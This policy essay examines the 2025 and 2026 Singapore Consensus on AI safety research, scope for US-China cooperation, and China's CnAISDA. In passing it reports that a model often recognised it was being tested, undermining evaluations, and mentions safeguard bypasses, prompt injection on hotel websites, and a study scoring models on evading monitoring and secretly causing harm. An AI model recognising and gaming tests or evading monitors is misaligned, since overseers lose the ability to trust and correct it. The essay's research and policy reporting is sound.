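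Control covers what people can do once a system is running. Control research aims to detect harmful behaviour, to let people correct or stop the system, and to keep people in charge even of systems more capable than they are. Stopping a system safely can be difficult, for example when it is driving a car. In 2025 this area also included tracking AI across society and preparing institutions for accidents and misuse.

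### What changed in 2026

A year later, the contributors turned that last group of topics into a fourth area, societal resilience. They reasoned that prevention was failing too often for society to rely on it. Resilience research covers ways to repair vulnerable software faster, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and share reports of serious incidents.

It also covers how developers use AI inside their own companies. They use their most capable models before anyone outside sees them, including to run safety tests and oversee other models. Bengio and colleagues warn that this makes it harder for even the companies to understand their own safety process. Researchers still lack basic measures, such as the share of research effort that comes from AI rather than people.

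Misuse receives much more attention than in 2025. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that photorealistic AI videos depicting child sexual abuse increased by more than 26,000% between 2024 and 2025. New models had also raised the number of vulnerabilities people found in some critical software by over 1,000%, which is partly good news because defenders can repair the ones they find. In one competition, participants found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 commercial AI systems.

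Open-weight models make misuse harder to prevent, and their safeguards remain weak. In the 2025 edition, Song and colleagues wrote that a few dozen steps of further training on harmful data often undid the best available protections. The 2026 edition reports that the best methods for making a model unlearn dangerous knowledge withstand only several hundred steps. The two figures may describe different methods, but protections that weak would not stop a determined attacker for long in either case.

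Filtering the training data, which the IDAIS signatories in London also proposed, looks more promising. In one study, a model trained without text about biological hazards was over ten times as resistant to learning the subject later as models protected after training. Bengio and colleagues caution that nobody knows which other abilities this works for, or how to filter data reliably on a large scale.

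The remaining change concerns models that can tell when people are testing them. When Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model very often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that its results couldn't provide reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned. The contributors want tests that contain fewer clues and are harder to game, and they want outsiders to have secure access to run them. This is one of the clearest opportunities on the list for somebody deciding where to work. The problem affects every developer's models, and a test that one laboratory's model has learned to recognise may still work on another's.

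### Ten principles for AI agents

The 2026 edition comes with a companion report on AI agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision. Most of the main text is about research that remains to be done, whereas the companion report collects practices that companies and governments already use or recommend. It groups these practices under ten principles and applies each principle to a hypothetical agent that books business travel.

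| Principle | What it requires | The travel agent |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The agent has only the permissions its current task needs | It can read the employee's calendar but not the payroll |
| Traceable identity | Others can tell which agent acted, and for whom | The airline can check which company authorised the booking |
| Auditability | People can reconstruct what the agent did | The company keeps a record that nobody can secretly alter |
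| Validated deployment | Tests before release match the agent's autonomy and the stakes | It makes hundreds of mock bookings before it gets a credit card |
| Adversarial resilience | The agent can withstand, detect and recover from attacks | It ignores instructions that a thief has hidden on a hotel's website |
| Multi-agent stability | Agents don't cause failures by interacting | One false cancellation notice doesn't make a thousand agents rebook at once |
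| Runtime assurance | The agent continues to behave as it did in testing | A separate monitor notices if it starts exceeding the budget |
| Interruptibility | People can pause, stop and reverse its actions, and it can't prevent them | The employee can halt it and cancel the ticket |
| Legibility | People can understand why the agent acted | It explains why it chose a longer route |
| Human oversight | People make the decisions that carry the highest stakes | A manager approves expensive tickets that the company can't return |

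Much of the evidence comes from documents that companies and regulators in different countries wrote separately. Huawei forbids agents on its operating system from disabling the "back" key or otherwise trapping a user, and OpenAI has argued that agents should be unable to stop a user from shutting them down. EU law requires human overseers of high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, and a Chinese standards committee asks for "one-click control" of highly autonomous ones. Alibaba also wrote a framework for authorising agents' actions together with two American companies, Cisco and Okta.

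This kind of agreement is in one way more convincing than a signed statement, because the companies have commercial reasons to want agents that customers trust. But a published policy doesn't prove that the company follows it. Bengio and colleagues also find that some of the principles are more mature than others. Least privilege is fairly well established because engineers have limited software permissions for decades, while research on how large groups of agents fail together has barely begun. In *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*, Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, said she expected such multi-agent systems to come up at the second exchange.

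Anthropic and the American company Perplexity both point out that human oversight weakens when people receive too many requests for approval, because they start to click "yes" without reading them. The companion report therefore favours asking for approval mainly when an action is risky or irreversible, and relaxing the requirement as an agent proves reliable.

The paper leaves out a harder problem, an agent that works exactly as its engineers built it and effectively pursues the wrong goal. The ten principles may limit the damage such an agent does, but they are closer to computer security than to alignment, so they give security engineers more ready-made material for collaboration than they give alignment researchers.

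### Who contributed in each year

The next table compares contributors' stated affiliations. The totals for China include committee members and the staff who wrote or organised the document.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People at Chinese institutions | About 15 | About 22 |
| Chinese companies | None | Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei and RealAI |
| Chinese universities and research bodies | Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Tsinghua, Fudan, Zhejiang University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) |
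| Western AI developers | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, with 11 people in all | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, with 6 people in all |
| Government bodies outside China and Singapore | British, French, Japanese and Korean institutes and the EU AI Office, among others | British, Japanese and Korean institutes, the EU AI Office and India's technology ministry |
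| US federal agencies | None | None |

The arrival of Chinese companies is the most important change. In 2025 the Chinese contributors came from universities, state-backed laboratories and Concordia AI, so the list showed little about what Chinese industry would accept. CAICT, which sent two people in 2026, also matters because its staff could build an idea from Singapore into the safety assessments it runs.

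But Alibaba is the only one of those companies that is among China's best-known developers of open-weight models. No contributor gave an affiliation with DeepSeek, Moonshot, Tencent or Z.ai. The contributors ask developers to filter training data and to test, before release, what a model could do if somebody retrained it for harm. Moonshot and DeepSeek would have to do much of that work, but they seem to have had no part in proposing it.

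Western developers sent fewer people than in the previous year. METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research, which test models or study how to control them, contributed in 2025 but don't appear among the affiliations for 2026. Their absence is a loss, because much of the new edition concerns tests that models can recognise, with which these groups have unusual experience. Bengio and colleagues still cite their work.

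The US government's absence probably matters most. The American and Chinese governments may soon compare methods for testing models, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would be the natural American body to do it. British, Japanese, Korean and Chinese experts have discussed such methods in Singapore for two years, but no one from the center has been listed among them. Researchers at American universities and companies can report back informally, but they can't say what the US government would accept.

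The rest of the world has a small role, except for Singapore, which supplied a large share of the contributors in both years. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the contributors represented only some regions and that the text was written in English.

### Whether the list sets priorities

The 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus lists about 35 research directions under seven policy headings, from cyberattacks to mental health. Bengio and colleagues write that contributors largely agreed on what belongs on the list but not on how to rank it. This might frustrate a funder with money for only one project. Because the topics range from fake nude images to runaway AI research, almost any safety researcher can use the list to justify continuing their current work.

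The procedure encourages this, because asking for an extra topic does the other participants no harm, while asking to remove one may offend the colleague who works on it. Still, three topics that had their own headings in the first edition don't have them in the second: the science of measuring AI risk, "model organisms" (models that researchers deliberately build with a fault in order to study it), and corrigibility (a system's willingness to let authorised people change its goals or shut it down). The additions were announced but the removals were not, so readers can't tell whether the contributors had come to think these topics less important.

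Some passages do help researchers choose what to work on. Bengio and colleagues consider the science of protecting children from AI-generated abuse comparatively mature, and think the main obstacle is that companies haven't agreed on standards and adopted them. They think better tests for dangerous abilities may be critical within several months, so a researcher who took both judgements seriously would work on the tests.

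The Singapore Consensus also states that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. This somewhat weakens the case for any research agenda and favours working inside a company. If a developer ignores an existing safeguard, an employee who persuades it to use that safeguard may do more good than an academic who invents another.

The breadth of the Singapore Consensus is more useful internationally than within one country. A researcher can cite it to justify work on a topic as long as the topic is listed. For example, a researcher at a Chinese company that treats safety as compliance who wants to study loss of control can now show a manager that the document lists it as a priority and that Zhou Bowen and Andrew Yao helped oversee the document.

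The organisers could rank the topics without narrowing the agenda by asking each contributor to divide an imaginary budget among them, then publishing the average for each country and type of institution. Joint projects could start with any topics to which both Chinese and Western researchers gave large shares. If their priorities differed, the results would at least show how far the consensus extends.

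### Who has used it

Singapore's officials hoped that governments and laboratories would use the first edition as a practical plan. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article by IMDA staff for the OECD's AI website, calls that edition a shared research roadmap and a common language that Southeast Asian countries could use to coordinate research and regulation. The article also describes a red-teaming challenge in which experts from several Asian countries, including China, tested models in regional languages. The challenge shows that Singapore can bring Chinese testers into practical work, but the article doesn't present it as a result of the Consensus.

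Funding has been slower to become public. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, Teo (2026) welcomed "offers of funding" for projects that the Consensus prioritises and hoped that they would lead "from dialogue to action". She didn't name the funders or the amounts. The offers may be substantial, but other researchers can't apply for the money without knowing who is offering it.

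Two of Singapore's own policies closely match the list. On the day of that speech, Teo announced a programme to accredit independent companies that test AI, which the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* calls the first of its kind in Asia. Both editions include a call for better third-party testing. At an online leaders' meeting hosted by Norway and Finland in October 2026, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). Shared incident reporting is one of the topics the 2026 contributors considered important in every policy area.

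The match doesn't prove that the scientists influenced either policy. Singapore was already promoting AI testing before the second exchange, and its officials help to write the Consensus, so the document may reflect ideas the government already had. The evidence would be stronger if a funder outside Singapore asked grant applicants to address problems from the list, or if, say, CAICT and the British institute, which both had people at the 2026 exchange, ran a joint study. Until then, researchers can use the Consensus to find a topic and likely partners, but will need to find funding elsewhere.

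## Which safety research rivals can share without helping each other race

The Singapore Consensus rests on the belief that competitors can share a good deal of safety research. People who would rather strengthen one country's AI ecosystem worry that a rival will use what it learns to build more powerful AI sooner. Both views can be right, because safety research ranges from forms for reporting accidents to tests of whether a model can help design a nerve agent.

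### Areas of mutual interest

The two editions of the Consensus define an "area of mutual interest" slightly differently. In 2025, Song and colleagues used the term for research and information that developers would find it in their own interest to share widely. A year later, Casper and Mindermann used it for work on which developers can collaborate with "minimal downside risks". The newer definition is easier to meet, since research can be harmless to share without doing anyone much good. Both editions give carefully defined risk thresholds as their first example. An American and a Chinese developer can agree on how much help with cyberattacks makes a model too dangerous to release without teaching each other how to build a better model.

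Both editions cite Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), whose *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* examines what could go wrong when rivals work together. None of the 22 authors lists a Chinese institution, and two work for the Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS. A Chinese team might have worried about different things, such as letting foreign inspectors see which chips a data centre contains while Washington restricts their sale.

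### How sharing can go wrong

Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks, two of which concern capabilities. Joint research may advance the most capable AI in the world, or it may help one rival catch up with the other. They give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a safety technique in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to favour the kind they prefer. This makes a chatbot less likely to give harmful answers, but it also makes it more useful to customers. Sharing even a small trick can help a rival. To find out how much harm a model could do, testers look for instructions that bring out its best performance, and telling a model to "think step by step" once improved its results on many tasks.

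To help spot some of these cases, *Safetywashing* (2024) recommends that anyone who publishes a new safety test also report how closely its scores correlate with models' general capability. If models do better on the test whenever they become more capable, work aimed at raising the score may mostly produce more capable models. A researcher should hesitate to share such work with a rival, and might also question whether it counts as safety research.

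Another risk is that researchers will expose secrets that have little to do with AI. To estimate how much damage an AI-run cyberattack could do to a country's digital infrastructure, they may need to know where that infrastructure is weak. Their findings would then be useful to an attacker.

The remaining risk is deliberate harm. An engineer helping to build software that checks whether countries are keeping an agreement could hide a flaw in the software that lets their own government fake compliance. Joint work can also give cover for harmful acts. If two countries set up a computing cluster for safety experiments, one of them could use it to develop a weapon while its staff appeared to be doing the agreed research.

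### How four research areas compare

Bucknall and colleagues rated these risks for verification (ways to check claims about AI systems), protocols (written procedures and best practices), infrastructure (shared computers and software) and evaluations (tests of what models can do).

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
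| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification is well suited to sharing between rivals because its purpose is to confirm a claim. A verifier checks only whether a company's own account of its training data is true, whereas a tester who tries to find out what the data was may uncover trade secrets. Rivals can therefore agree in advance on what they will reveal. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, let countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors whose resolution the treaty fixed.

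Cooperation still carries some risk because engineers who build checks into AI chips may have to learn a lot about the chips. Bucknall and colleagues propose reducing the risk of hidden flaws by developing verification tools in the open and paying people to find weaknesses.

Better verification would also answer an important American objection to any agreement. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, told Fox News in September that "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He is largely right for now, because methods for checking how a country uses its AI chips are at an early stage, and mathematical proofs that a system meets its specification don't yet work for large language models. But researchers could make verification possible even if the two governments never trust each other.

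Protocols are the safest area because they mostly consist of what both sides already know. Two countries could, for example, agree on what counts as an AI incident. The danger is more political than technical, as governments and companies have often tried to write international standards that favour their own products. Bucknall and colleagues say that Chinese actors have done this, but only in exceptional cases.

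The ratings for infrastructure and evaluations each cover activities with very different risks. A shared computing cluster is easy to misuse, while sharing general software for running tests, such as the British institute's Inspect, reveals very little. Writing a benchmark together is much less risky than giving a rival's testers access to an unreleased model. This may be why Casper and Mindermann include "risk evaluations" among areas of mutual interest, although Bucknall and colleagues found evaluations harder to share than verification or protocols.

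These ratings are judgements by Bucknall and colleagues, who assessed only the risks of cooperation and left the benefits for later research. Protocols probably look so safe partly because they contain little that is new. A researcher who chose a topic from the table alone might write standards for years and never work on harder problems, such as models that can recognise when they are being tested.

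The ratings also leave out a drawback of sharing evaluations. Once many developers have a test, some will train on it, deliberately or by accident, and their scores will be less informative. Two countries might do better to exchange the method for writing a test and keep the questions to themselves.

### When a shared method stops helping

Suppose an American developer and a Chinese developer each have an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster (all numbers in this example are invented). The chance that neither causes one is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so the chance that at least one does is 19%. The American developer then finds a safety method that halves its own risk.

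| What happens | American developer's risk | Chinese developer's risk | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the method | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| The American developer keeps it | 5% | 10% | 14.5% |
| It shares the method | 5% | 5% | 9.75% |
| It shares, and both then speed up | 7.5% | 7.5% | 14.4% |
| It shares, and both speed up even more | 9% | 9% | 17.2% |

The shared risk matters to Americans as well as to the Chinese. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) repeats a warning that a cyberattack shutting down much of Chinese manufacturing would affect the world about as much as COVID did.

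Sharing nearly halves the joint risk if neither developer changes its behaviour. If sharing makes both of them go faster and each one's risk exceeds about 7.5%, the joint risk is higher than if the American developer had kept the method to itself. Each developer's risk reaches that level when racing cancels about half of the method's effect.

But this assumes that the American developer would have stayed careful if it had kept the method to itself. It might have used the extra safety as a reason to go faster anyway. If that had raised its own risk to 7.5%, the joint risk without sharing would have been 16.75%, and sharing would still have been better. So the case for secrecy depends on whether developers race because the method is shared or because their systems are safer.

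Economists call it risk compensation when people respond to better protection by taking more risks. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* explains how this could happen with AI, using a model that Robert Trager and four colleagues developed in 2022. A developer that has limited its system's performance for safety can use a new safety method to build a more powerful system at the same risk as before. A reckless developer is already getting as much performance as it can, so the method makes its system safer. Small improvements may therefore fail to reduce the risk from careful developers, while large ones reduce the risk from both kinds.

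If the leading Chinese laboratories treat safety mainly as compliance, as Alvin Wang Graylin found, they have less caution to relax in response to a shared safety method, so the method might do more good there than at a careful Western company. The argument is weaker if the method also makes higher performance possible, as reinforcement learning from human feedback does.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) also finds that racing cancels only part of the gain. In its model, when safety work becomes more effective, racing laboratories raise the share of their resources spent on research from 50% to 61%. The risk still falls, but only to 66%. The model is very pessimistic and its results are not forecasts, and nobody knows whether real developers would cancel more than half of the benefit.

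*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that pause AI development for 36 months. If the country that is behind does as much safety research as the leader, the chance of a global catastrophe falls from 2.3% to 1.6%. However, safety research in this model never speeds up AI development, so the calculation leaves out the main objection to sharing. That assumption is easier to defend during a pause than during a race, because inspectors would be checking that nobody was using the research to build stronger systems. The same inspectors could check the safety programmes at little extra cost.

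In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified AI race. Players who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and players also reacted to what their opponent had just done. If company leaders behave at all similarly, a company may reduce risk by showing a rival that it is being careful, even without sharing a method, which is another reason to work on verification.

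### Boeing, Airbus and nuclear locks

Both editions of the Singapore Consensus compare AI developers with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but work together on safety information and standards. An accident can hurt a whole industry as well as the company responsible. Casper and Mindermann similarly argue that a few well-known AI incidents anywhere could cause enough unease to keep everyone from enjoying the technology's benefits.

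The comparison with aviation works better for ordinary failures, such as an agent that deletes a customer's files, than for dangerous capabilities. An engineer who explains why part of an aircraft cracked is unlikely to help anybody attack a country, but a detailed account of how an AI agent broke into a company's network could serve as instructions for another attack. Boeing and Airbus are also based in allied countries, while the United States and China are military rivals, and each might gain from knowing the weaknesses of the other's systems.

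Aviation has mature systems for reporting accidents and near misses, but AI mostly doesn't. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. A crash is also hard to hide, but a company can keep quiet about a model that misbehaved during internal testing.

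Anthropic and OpenAI's failure to agree on stress-testing each other's models suggests that AI companies find it hard to share even within one country. *On closed-door AI safety research* accepts that laboratories should hold back some dangerous results, but argues that some withholding is hoarding and calls for better ways to tell the two apart.

A nuclear example fits the relationship between Washington and Beijing better. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both countries wanted to avoid accidental escalation, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without giving away weapon secrets. A way to stop an AI system from copying itself might meet the same conditions. Many other safety methods won't, because researchers can't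 explain them without revealing how they trained the model.

### What Chinese and Western researchers already share

American and Chinese scientists still write papers together. Knight's *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS* counted 141 papers (2.7%) with collaboration between American and Chinese laboratories at the large AI conference in 2025, compared with 134 of 4,497 (3.0%) the year before. These figures cover all AI research. In safety research, according to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook Britain in 2017 as American researchers' most frequent foreign partner and remained so through 2022, though most American papers had no foreign co-authors.

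The best example of a joint protocol is *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025). It follows up on the Beijing red line against AI systems that improve themselves without human approval and assistance, and tries to work out what meaningful human control would require. Its 13 authors included people from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Fudan, Tsinghua, the American group Redwood Research and the Safe AI Forum. After a two-day workshop with 20 participants, they recommended that before AI agents automate most of a developer's research, people there should thoroughly understand how it trains its systems and tests their safety, and be able to detect agents that misuse computing power. They proposed that a developer has reached that level of automation when giving up its agents would reduce productivity more than dismissing half of its software engineers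 and researchers.

For the more dangerous stage, when AI could rapidly improve to catastrophic capabilities, they recommended that developers quickly warn their home governments of new risks and protect their software even from very well-resourced attackers. American and Chinese companies could do both without telling each other anything. Better security would also make it harder for either country to steal the other's models. Bucknall and colleagues would call this coordination, in which rivals pursue the same goal separately, rather than collaboration, in which they work together.

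A more recent paper shows that some collaboration on evaluations is possible too. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models from Chinese and American companies. They scored each model on whether it pursues unintended aims, could do serious harm and can evade monitoring. They multiplied the three scores because a model with no harmful abilities is not very dangerous, whatever its aims.

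The team compared the results with how often the models secretly did something harmful in 400 simulated cases. Across models, the correlation was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match. For particular models in particular scenarios it was only 0.57, so the score seems better at ranking models than at predicting a specific failure. The sample of thirteen models is also small. But the researchers relied mostly on existing benchmarks, which suggests that useful joint work on loss of control can begin without exchanging secrets.

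Ten of the collaboration's eleven authors work at Tsinghua or the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. The other, Sören Mindermann of Cambridge, also co-wrote the papers by Clymer and Bucknall. These projects therefore show that joint work is possible, but not that it is common.

The World Internet Conference proposes expanding it. Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another Cambridge researcher, led its report, which recommends that countries start by exchanging test methods. They could then write benchmarks and red-team models together under controlled conditions, and perhaps eventually accept each other's results. Contributors included people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, but nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. American companies would have to join before anyone could test their unreleased models this way.

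Government institutes have already run joint tests. The UK AI Security Institute describes three tests by an international network of these institutes, starting in November 2024. The second examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third tested AI agents. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) reports that Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while Britain led on cybersecurity. Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the European Commission also took part.

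Neither China nor the United States appears among the participants in the second or third test, so the network has mainly shown that friendly governments can test models together. If Chinese and American institutes tried joint testing, they would need a subject that reveals no military secrets. Bucknall and colleagues suggest false or biased content, but the two governments would struggle to agree on an unbiased answer to a question about Taiwan. Fraud would probably be easier, because both governments treat it as a crime and testers could use invented victims and bank accounts.

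## The China AI Safety and Development Association and its influence in Beijing

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) would probably represent China if China ever joined the joint tests that other governments' safety institutes run. Several scientists who signed IDAIS statements also lead this network, so its record is useful evidence of how much influence they have in China.

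*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie study, gives the fullest account of CnAISDA. It draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Communist Party documents. It came out only four months after the association's launch, so it is much better evidence of how CnAISDA began than of what it has achieved. In 2024, before the association existed, Elmgren and Guest had searched public sources for Chinese bodies that did similar work to the British and American AI safety institutes. Most of CnAISDA's eventual members appear in the paper that resulted, IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*.

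### Members and leaders

CnAISDA has eight members. Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences are academic institutions. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute are state-backed laboratories. The other two, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), are think tanks under the industry ministry.

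Unlike the others in the group, CCID has little to do with AI, and much of its work is supporting industry bodies such as the semiconductor association. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may handle administration or represent industrial development in a group with many safety advocates.

Tsinghua is the centre of the network, and the network's listed address and telephone number are both at the university. Chinese academics often advise party leaders, and Tsinghua has long had close ties with foreign universities, so its professors are well placed to bring ideas from abroad to those leaders. But they aren't independent of the state. University presidents in China are generally party officials, and research priorities stay in line with national ones.

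Xue Lan is an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. He also chaired a committee advising the science ministry, which in 2021 published ethical norms calling for AI to stay under human control at all times. Andrew Yao brings scientific prestige, and Xi Jinping has publicly praised his work in a letter. Yao gives much the same warnings in China as abroad. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in 2024, he compared advanced AI to a new and far more powerful species and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated."

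Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, has been CnAISDA's main public champion, although she doesn't appear on its website. She wrote that it had government support, but no official confirmed this publicly until July 2025, when Huo Fupeng did so at the World AI Conference, according to Concordia AI. Huo directs a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan writes that he and others heard that CnAISDA comes under the NDRC, although it isn't formally part of the government. If so, its patron is powerful but also leads the national campaign to spread AI through the economy.

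The association's name shows the same balance, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues think the English version may be meant to reassure foreigners.

### Comparison with the British and American institutes

| Function | British institute | American center | CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Government body | Government body within the Commerce Department | Coalition of existing institutions |
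| Staff and money | More than 100 full-time staff and £50 million a year | About $10 million, by the figure ChinaTalk mentions | No staff or budget of its own as of October 2025 |
| Testing models | Yes, for example for help with cyberattacks | Yes, under voluntary agreements with five leading companies | No, though several members test models |
| Research | Yes, including work on safety cases | Yes, especially on measurement | Only through its members |
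| Standards | Helps to develop them | Part of the national standards agency | Promotes them, and some members help to write Chinese ones |
| Work with other countries | One of several functions | One of several functions | The main function |

Canada, France and India had each already chosen a network that divided the work among existing organisations. The founders of China's network paid more attention to catastrophic risks. When France and India announced theirs in January 2025, neither mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control, while the document CnAISDA presented at its launch a month later referred to "catastrophic or existential risks".

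The American center is weaker than it appears in the table. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that in April 2026 the White House forced out the center's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the center to pause publication of its model evaluations. The center also can't stop a company from releasing a model. The British institute is therefore a better guide to what China lacks.

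CnAISDA has no testers, so it can only introduce a foreign institute to a member that can compare results with it. Some foreign governments did not need an introduction. Singapore worked with the Beijing Academy on red-teaming, and the British institute had already approached Chinese organisations. CnAISDA is probably more useful to governments that don't know which of China's many competing institutions to contact.

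### How CnAISDA came about

Some Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic AI risk since at least the late 2010s, but officials cared mainly about the political content AI systems might produce. Foreign contacts gave the scientists' concerns more credibility. In May 2023, leading Chinese academics and businesspeople signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The first IDAIS meeting followed in October.

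In November, Britain invited China to its summit at Bletchley Park despite fierce opposition. China's delegation, a group of academics led by a vice minister of science, joined the other governments in signing a declaration that warned of possible catastrophic harm. At the summit, Britain and the United States announced the first two safety institutes, which gave Chinese experts a model to copy.

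They began to discuss a national institute openly in June 2024, when several Chinese panellists at a Beijing conference responded enthusiastically to remarks by Max Tegmark. The next month, the party leadership met and called for a system to supervise AI safety, but did not specify which risks it meant. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then set up institutions and websites, hoping to become the national institute. In September, Zeng Yi showed a slide at the United Nations with the name "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", a literal translation of CnAISDA's Chinese name.

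The United States was preparing to host the first meeting of an international network of safety institutes in San Francisco that November. According to Sheehan, foreign contacts told China that it would need its own institute even to be considered for an invitation. Chinese experts who cared about safety pressed the government to create one, but different parts of the bureaucracy competed to control it. The competition ended with the formation of a coalition, and no single part of the bureaucracy won control.

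The association was formed too late for the San Francisco meeting of the international network of AI safety institutes. The network's ten initial members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Some Chinese experts joined sessions as individuals. Before the association's Paris launch, DigiChina couldn't tell whether Chinese officials had been slow, whether the organisers wanted only like-minded countries, or whether Beijing had feared the embarrassment of a refusal. Sheehan's account shows that the bureaucracy was slow, but an earlier decision might not have brought an invitation.

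### Borrowed ideas or a seat abroad

Singer and colleagues credit CnAISDA's creation to policy entrepreneurs, people who use their reputation and contacts to turn an idea into policy. In their account, Chinese experts met foreign colleagues who shared their fears, saw what other governments were building, and adapted it to China's political language of balancing development with security. No treaty required China to do this, but the government could support the idea because it also served the national interest. If this is right, contact between scientists can affect a country's institutions even while their governments compete.

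The launch document supports this explanation. It calls on scientists and governments to agree on risks and red lines, and to set "early warning thresholds" for dangerous systems. IDAIS signatories had used both terms in Beijing and Venice the year before. Yao and Xue, who had taken part in the dialogues, spoke at the launch. The government-supported network was now repeating proposals that a few scientists had made in closed meetings.

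It weakened one of them in translation. The Chinese text calls for early warnings about potentially catastrophic systems but includes no thresholds. A company can check whether its model has passed a threshold, whereas almost anything might count as a warning.

Some Chinese thinking about AI risk developed domestically. DigiChina notes that CAICT published a framework for AI security in 2018, before today's AI safety community had formed. Officials therefore already had their own ideas about what AI *anquan* (safety or security) required when foreign warnings about runaway systems reached them. This made the subject easier to raise in Beijing, but also easier to redirect towards censorship and cybersecurity.

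The less flattering explanation is that Beijing wanted a place in international discussions and used CnAISDA to get one while giving up almost nothing at home. CnAISDA made its debut abroad, had a website only in English, and put no new requirements on Chinese developers. Singer and colleagues largely agree with this view of Beijing's motives.

The two explanations are compatible, because the founders seem to have been sincerely worried while the government seems to have backed them mainly for other reasons. What the founders have since got from the government is therefore better evidence of their influence than the government's original motives for backing them.

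### What it has done since Paris

CnAISDA's most visible success was a three-hour plenary session on development and safety that it organised at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Concordia AI says no main session at the conference had focused explicitly on AI safety before. Shanghai's executive vice mayor opened the session, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio took part. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. According to AI Frontiers, CnAISDA's panels that week covered subjects such as technical verification, which many in the audience were probably hearing about for the first time.

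The plenary also produced a new version of the safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies had made in December 2024. The original commitments borrowed from foreign examples. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), they resembled the promises companies had made in Seoul, and CAICT pointed to OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks when it asked companies to share their methods for evaluating risks.

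The revision was less impressive. It added commitments to take part in international dialogues and to assess misuse in high-risk settings, but dropped the specific references to AI agents and robots. The five new signatories, Honor, Vivo, ZTE, Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, are better known for phones, telecoms equipment and cybersecurity than for frontier models. CAICT published 43 examples of how companies were carrying out the commitments, but these were too general to show what any one company had done.

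China kept a lower profile at the next international summit, in India in February 2026. IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* describes a smaller Chinese delegation than in Paris, with fewer speeches and announcements, and suggests that the timing may partly explain this. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, which Xue leads, still supplied an expert to one of the summit's working groups, and another of its researchers attended a side event on the science of frontier AI safety, both under Tsinghua's name.

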